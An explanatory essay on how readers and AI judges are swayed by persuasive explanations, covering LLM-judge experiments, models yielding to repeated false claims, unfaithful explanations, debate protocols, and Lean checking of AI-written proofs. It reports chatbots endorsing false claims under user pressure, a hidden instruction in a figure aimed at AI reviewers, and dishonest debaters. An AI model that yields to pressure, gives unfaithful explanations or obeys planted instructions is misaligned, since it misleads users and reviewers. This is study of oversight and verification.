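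The judges also used the images. When the researchers replaced the images with blanks for 11 of the judges, d′ fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. Explanations had less influence when the judge could work out the answer. On 70 easier questions, the judges answered 93% correctly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers to these questions when they saw no explanation and 77% when they saw a persuasive one, a drop of 7 points instead of 12 or 13. People were also harder to mislead on problems they could check, but persuasive explanations sometimes misled even judges that knew the answer.

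Two of the 14 judges didn't become more willing to accept answers when they saw supporting explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and between 63.5% and 67.7% with supporting explanations. Vacuous text moved its threshold for accepting answers by the same small amount as real explanations, so the support in the real explanations seems to have made no difference.

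Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the best of the 14 at telling correct answers from wrong ones in the first place. But that can't be the whole reason for its resistance, because Gemini 3 Flash answered more of the questions correctly (74% against 65%) and still accepted more wrong answers when it read explanations. The settings may have helped. The researchers turned each judge's reasoning down as far as its provider allowed, which was "low" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, "minimal" for the other Gemini models, and off for the GPT models.

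GPT-5.6 Luna is a less convincing exception. It started with a d′ of about 0.2, close to guessing, and improved when it read explanations. But it also improved when it read vacuous text, which contained no information about the image. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, explanations misled it too.

That separate set gave a similar result overall. Judges rejected 73% of wrong answers shown without an explanation and 57.5% of those shown with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object the answer named, which was the wrong object, the figure fell to 50%.

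Giving the judges instructions had mixed results. The most effective instruction, to be conservative about accepting answers, raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by almost 23 points but slightly lowered another's. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict didn't remove the effect of explanations either.

These results come from questions about images, where the judge has to weigh a written explanation against the image. A judge grading a proof or a program can find the mistake in the text itself. Four people who checked a sample of the reference answers agreed with 93% of them, so a few of the answers marked wrong were probably right.

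### Models that give way to argument

The judges in JUPE gave a verdict after reading one explanation, but a user in a conversation can keep arguing. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes tests of seven models in long conversations. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that when a user kept repeating a false statement, the share of replies that endorsed it ranged from 0.08% to 12.3% across the models. GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven endorsed false statements more often on obscure topics, where users are also less likely to recognize the error.

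Some models accepted a statement in one reply and rejected it in the next. Researchers would miss this if they asked each question only once. The study's senior author, the cardiologist Marvin Slepian, warned that someone relying on such a model for a critical decision might act or not act "based simply on chance".

DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable when users became more argumentative, mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers couldn't reliably tell whether it was agreeing. Slepian says the same flaws persisted over the three years of the study, but all seven models are old by current standards, so this isn't evidence about today's systems.

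Tan, Chin and colleagues put a model under more pressure in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. They gave GPT-4o, another older model, sustained misleading arguments about questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and it answered only 27% of them correctly.

A model that never changed its answers would avoid these failures, but it would also ignore users who were right. Tan and colleagues therefore test how models respond to valid corrections as well as to misleading arguments. In the Arizona study, four of the seven models corrected all their errors when they got a second chance. This result alone doesn't show that they weighed the arguments, because a model that drops any answer a user questions would also drop all its wrong ones. Researchers have to show that a model changes wrong answers more readily than right ones.

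If an AI would eventually agree with a user who keeps arguing, whether or not the user is right, its agreement is no better evidence than the disciple's agreement with the guru in Goldman's example. A user who takes that agreement as confirmation may come away believing a false claim, with a well-written explanation of it.

### Plausible, faithful and correct explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the answer. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful, and even a faithful one can be incorrect. Suppose an AI system says that the water level falls when the stone leaves the canoe, and explains the displacement properly. If it got the answer by recalling that this puzzle has a surprising solution, its explanation is correct and plausible but unfaithful. Now suppose it says that the level rises because it overlooked the canoe's displacement, and its explanation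 shows that reasoning. This explanation is faithful, and many readers will find it plausible, but it is wrong.

The experiments contain clear examples of unfaithful explanations. In the re-run of Wen's reading task, the model chose the same letter almost every time, so the story details it cited can't have decided its answers. In JUPE, GPT-5.4 mini was given answers and told to write the plain explanations as if it had reached those answers itself. These explanations swayed the judges about as much as reasoning the model had produced along with its answer.

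Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plausible to Actionable* that researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations or by comparing them with explanations that people wrote. Neither method can detect whether an explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misreports the system's reasoning. If one system reports its reasoning accurately and another makes up the same explanation afterwards, a rater has no reason to score them differently.

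Ratings don't establish correctness either, unless the raters check the answer. For JUPE, four people rated a sample of explanations for coherence and were told to ignore whether the answers were correct. The reasoning traces and persuasive explanations averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and the sample included explanations of answers that GPT-5.4 mini had made wrong on purpose. Raters who are asked to judge correctness but can't check it can likewise assess little besides coherence.

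An expert's rating is better evidence than a layperson's that an explanation is correct. As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in a diagnosis that a patient finds convincing, so researchers should record who gave the ratings. But even a doctor can't tell from the text whether the model based its diagnosis on the symptoms it lists or on something else in the patient's record.

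Testing an explanation's faithfulness requires evidence beyond its text. Researchers often remove the parts of the input identified as decisive in the explanation and check whether the answer changes. If a model's explanation attributes a review's positive rating to the word "delightful", but the model gives the same rating without that word, the explanation is suspect.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this method is unreliable for language models. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and removing even a comma can change its answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the missing words mattered. They also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so it is unlikely to describe that process accurately. This argument, from an opinion paper, gives reason to doubt such explanations in general but doesn't show how often they are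 unfaithful.

Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who only wants to know about the pond can use an unfaithful explanation if they can check each step. But a loan applicant rejected by an AI system needs to know why the system rejected them. If the explanation cites their income but the system actually based its decision on their address, they could spend a year earning more money and be rejected again, even if every statement about their income is true.

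## Checks that do not depend on how an argument sounds

The rejected loan applicant would learn more from having the lender rerun the application with a different address than from rereading the explanation, because the result wouldn't depend on how well the explanation was written. Similar checks exist for websites, chatbot answers and mathematical proofs, though each tests only part of what a reader wants to know.

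### Leaving the page

The website of the American College of Pediatricians has an official-looking logo and the motto "Best for Children". The College has an estimated 200 to 500 members and broke away from the American Academy of Pediatrics in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The Academy has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) showed people an article about bullying from each organization and gave them up to five minutes per site to judge how trustworthy the site was. Participants could leave the site and search the web. They earned two points for a specific and correct description of the organization, one for a vague description, and none for a wrong one.

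| Group | Average score for the College | Average score for the Academy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 professional fact-checkers | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 historians | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 25 Stanford students | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Every fact-checker found the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both were reliable, and most students preferred the College.

The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and judged it by features such as its logo and domain name. The fact-checkers opened new tabs to see what others said about the organization, which Wineburg and McGrew called *lateral reading*. Newspaper coverage, unlike the College's own site, is outside the College's control. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, looked the group up, and returned to the article more than a minute later knowing who had published it.

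Professional fact-checkers differ from students in many ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that lateral reading caused the better scores. A 2022 classroom study by Wineburg and colleagues is better evidence. High school students who had six lessons in the method improved more than students who had ordinary lessons.

Leaving the page to check a claim doesn't help people who search badly. Stanford News (2017) reports that even the historians and students who read laterally sometimes searched ineffectively, for example by leaving out quotation marks when looking for an exact phrase. In five experiments, Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched online to evaluate false news stories became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources.

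Lateral reading also checks the source rather than the argument. An anonymous commenter has no reputation to look up, so the reader has to search for the claim instead. Finding the bathwater argument on ten other sites is hardly any evidence that it is correct, because the sites may have copied each other or made the same mistake.

### Working a case with numbers

Readers can also put numbers into an argument, as with the litres of water in the canoe puzzle, but it matters which numbers they choose. If they calculate only the effect that the commenter mentions, they will find that a 10-litre stone raises a pond of 100 square metres by a tenth of a millimetre, and will trust the comment even more. Comparing the total displacement before and after the throw instead requires a figure for the loaded canoe, which readers may realize they don't know.

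An extreme case can expose the same gap. A 30 kg stone the size of a pea would displace almost no water when lying on the bottom, but in the canoe it would push the hull down as far as any other 30 kg stone.

A reader can also settle the sourdough question from Jones's experiments with arithmetic. A starter that weighs 1 gram on day 1 and doubles every day weighs 16 grams on day 5, 256 on day 9 and 512 on day 10. It reaches half its day 10 weight on day 9, so an argument for day 5 is wrong even if it sounds persuasive.

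This method works only if the reader can find a calculation that bears on the claim, and there is little direct evidence of how often people do. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, people who tried to write their own explanation became less satisfied with the one full of jargon, but noticing a gap in an explanation is easier than filling it. A test can also miss errors outside what it covers, as with the Stack Overflow code that connected to a server without checking its certificate.

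### A button that checks the answer

Chatbots could offer to do some of the checking. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each participant sent the chatbot one prompt from a list and got false information in return, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the chatbot more credible when its style was more conversational.

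The chatbot came in four versions. The first showed a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The second had a button that users had to click to check whether evidence supported the answer, and the third made that button optional. The fourth offered no check.

Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants did it.

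People who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, though that can't explain the results for people who had no choice. A bigger problem is that the chatbot always gave false information, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have done just as well. To find out whether the button helps people tell correct answers from false ones (discriminability, or d′) or only makes them harder to convince, researchers would have to include correct answers as well.

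### Hearing two opposed arguers

Someone who argues for a false claim can leave out whatever counts against it, but an opponent has a reason to bring it up. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about a story they can't read. Two AI debaters read the story and defended different answers to a question about it, while software showed the judges which quotations from the story were genuine. Human judges got 60% of the questions right without a debate and 88% with one. For AI judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. The genuine quotations probably helped,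 since they gave judges evidence to consider besides how well the debaters argued.

Probability theory shows what an opponent can add. Take the skilled arguer from the earlier table, who convinces readers of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. One convincing speech from this arguer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. Now suppose two such arguers take opposite sides, and each succeeds or fails independently. If the one defending the claim convinces the reader and the opponent doesn't, the ratio is

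(0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 2.1

With two plain arguers, who convince people of 50% of true claims and 10% of false ones, the ratio rises from 5 to 9. But the two skilled arguers are both convincing 86% of the time, and then a reader who can't tell which argument is stronger learns nothing.

In later experiments, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found that AI judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. But compared with judges answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Results on mathematics, programming and logic were mixed.

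Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had opinions. Those who heard two opposed AI advisers were about 10% more accurate than those who heard one. The gain was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for skeptics.

In Costello's work on conspiracy theories, a second conversation that rebutted the first more than undid its effect. But the AI in the second conversation was correcting known falsehoods, and no opponent argued back.

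Debate can also make answers less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Wynn, Satija and Hadfield had groups of AI models discuss a question before answering. Accuracy sometimes fell because models abandoned right answers after reading each other's wrong reasoning. The models had no fixed sides to defend, so none was assigned to challenge the others. But even a determined opponent may be unable to refute a long enough argument. In trials with human debaters in 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a case so complicated that the honest debater knew it was wrong but couldn't show where.

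A reader can ask an AI system for the best case against what it has just argued. The reply may include a fact that the first answer left out, which the reader can look up. If both cases sound good but neither gives the reader anything to check, the reader still doesn't know which is right.

### What a proof checker verifies

In mathematics, a program called a *proof checker* can check an argument, accepting it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the proof. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The result does not depend on whether a famous mathematician or an AI wrote the proof, or on how well it reads.

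Until recently, formally checking a proof took too much work for most papers. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

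On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that one of its AI models had written on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on.

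Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof and that about 45% of all the manuscripts came with Lean code. Lean would very probably have caught the error, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable. All three came from a single error, and if that error had been equally likely to start in any manuscript, there would have been about a 55% chance of it starting in one without code.

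Even when a paper comes with Lean code, Lean may not have checked its main result. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

### What people still have to read

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem with an error most readers would miss. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version replaces the positive whole numbers with Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

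That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement and Lean would reject every attempt. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates both kinds with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum:

| Formal version | What it says | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If the set isn't empty, some point has a value at least as high as every other point's | True, and takes a real proof |
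| Missing condition | The same, but the set may be empty | False, so no proof gets through |
| Wrong order | For every point, some point has a value at least as high | Trivially true, because each point matches itself |

Lean would accept a one-line proof of the last version, and a careless reader might mistake that version for the theorem. The version with the missing condition is the closest to the English sentence, which also omits the requirement that the set be nonempty. Mathematicians add that condition without noticing, much as the canoe commenter added a premise, but the mathematicians' addition is correct.

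Checking a statement can be easy or very hard. One of the OpenAI results is a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a trick. By contrast, the AI company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. This is good evidence against mistakes of the Fermat kind but not against a statement that is too weak.

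On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena said that people still hadn't done all the necessary tests for many of the papers, but saw no reason to expect failures.

AI reviewers could do some of this reading. *M2F* (2026) describes a system for translating textbooks into Lean in which AI reviewers sort the statements. People make the final decision, because the reviewing models may miss the same errors that the translating models make. The human auditors read every statement that the system had to prove and found nothing to correct, so AI translations can be faithful. A reviewer that reads prose can also be manipulated. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the color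 of the graph. The kernel doesn't read prose, so persuasive wording and hidden instructions can't affect its result.

Even when a formal proof is accepted and its statement is correct, the written proof it was translated from may be wrong, because an AI translating a faulty proof can replace the bad step with a good one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. The formal proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its steps.

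A proof checker can itself have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Users can reduce the risk by running a proof through several independent checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a checker bug without being asked to.

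Proof checkers are much less useful outside mathematics. Lean would accept the canoe commenter's argument if its four steps were written out, because the conclusion follows from the premises. It cannot check those premises against the fact that a loaded canoe sits lower in the water.

### Separate votes for quality and agreement

Forums can let readers vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it, as LessWrong and the EA Forum do. A reader can then reward the research in a comment without endorsing its conclusion, and later readers can see both scores.

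The two scores may not be very independent. An EA Forum member compared them in the year the agreement vote was introduced and found that they were strongly related. Readers may give higher marks to comments they agree with, or they may agree with good comments because those are more often right. Popular threads also collect more of both kinds of vote. The comments with the most agreement were mostly replies to criticism of the movement or its leaders, which suggests that people sometimes use the agreement vote to show support.

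On the EA Forum, long-standing members' votes can count for more, so an agreement score isn't a head count either. It also doesn't measure truth. If most readers of a thread have forgotten about the canoe, they will agree with the bathwater argument as well as admire it. To find out whether agreement votes favor correct claims, someone would have to check a sample of comments independently, as Attinger and colleagues did on the fertility forum.

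### Saying how far the author has checked

Some writers state how much they know about a subject and how they checked the text. Such a statement can help, because readers otherwise tend to infer expertise from style, but it can also fail. One reader of a LessWrong post about the danger of solar storms to power grids thought the author was an expert because the writing was so authoritative. The only warning sign was a note at the end thanking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for research.

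The author then added a disclaimer, but readers disagreed about what it meant. One said it could describe either an expert who had used AI to review a draft or a beginner who couldn't tell whether the AI's claims were true. To this reader, the disclaimer seemed to describe an expert, but the mistakes others had found suggested a beginner. The author explained that they had known almost nothing about the subject when they started.

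Readers learn very little from the disclosure "I used AI." A more useful disclosure would list which claims the author looked up, which ones an expert read and which ones nobody checked. Readers would still have to take the author's word for it, and an author who doesn't care what is true can write a convincing disclosure too.

### Restrictions on AI-written posts

Stack Overflow bans AI-written answers, and Hacker News discourages AI-written comments. These rules are meant to keep out text that looks good whether or not it is right. They don't test whether a post is correct, so they exclude correct AI answers and let in human mistakes.

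The rules are hard to enforce because moderators have to recognize AI writing from the text. dang, a Hacker News moderator, says that users may downvote or flag comments they think are generated, but that it is less clear whether they should accuse people in public, because it is easy to be wrong. In the case under discussion, dang had mistaken AI writing for human writing, and admitted to being unsure how to make the rules precise. In 2023, the company that runs Stack Overflow told its volunteer moderators to stop removing most posts they suspected were written by AI, because it believed they were punishing too many innocent people. Many moderators went on strike in protest.

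For the same reason, the effect of the bans is hard to measure. A count of removed posts leaves out AI posts that moderators missed and includes human posts they removed by mistake. Comparing answers from before and after a ban wouldn't isolate its effect either, because AI models improved and people's use of these sites changed over the same period. Better evidence would come from checking random samples of answers for correctness on similar sites with and without a ban.

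### When there is no cheap check

Some claims can't be checked in any of these ways. A reader can't look up the outcome of a forecast for the next 50 years or run an experiment to test whether a war was avoidable. Sometimes the only experts are the people having the argument. In these cases, a reader can still estimate how often similar arguments have convinced them of something false, as Scott Alexander did with theories about Noah's Flood, and change their belief only as much as the likelihood ratio justifies.

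What they should do also depends on the stakes. Take the earlier reader whose belief in a claim rose from 30% to 46% after a convincing argument. Acting on the claim makes sense if

P(true) × gain if it is true > P(false) × loss if it is false

Before reading the argument, the reader needed a possible gain more than 2.3 times the possible loss to act on the claim. After reading it, a gain 1.2 times the loss is enough. The argument may therefore justify trying something easy and reversible, such as a different way of organizing notes, but not giving up chemotherapy for ginger, where the possible loss is enormous and the claim was very unlikely to start with.

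When the stakes are high, a check may be worth doing even if it takes a lot of effort. The solar storm post's author doubted that searching for sources with Google would have led to fewer errors than using AI. They thought their mistake was not emailing any experts.
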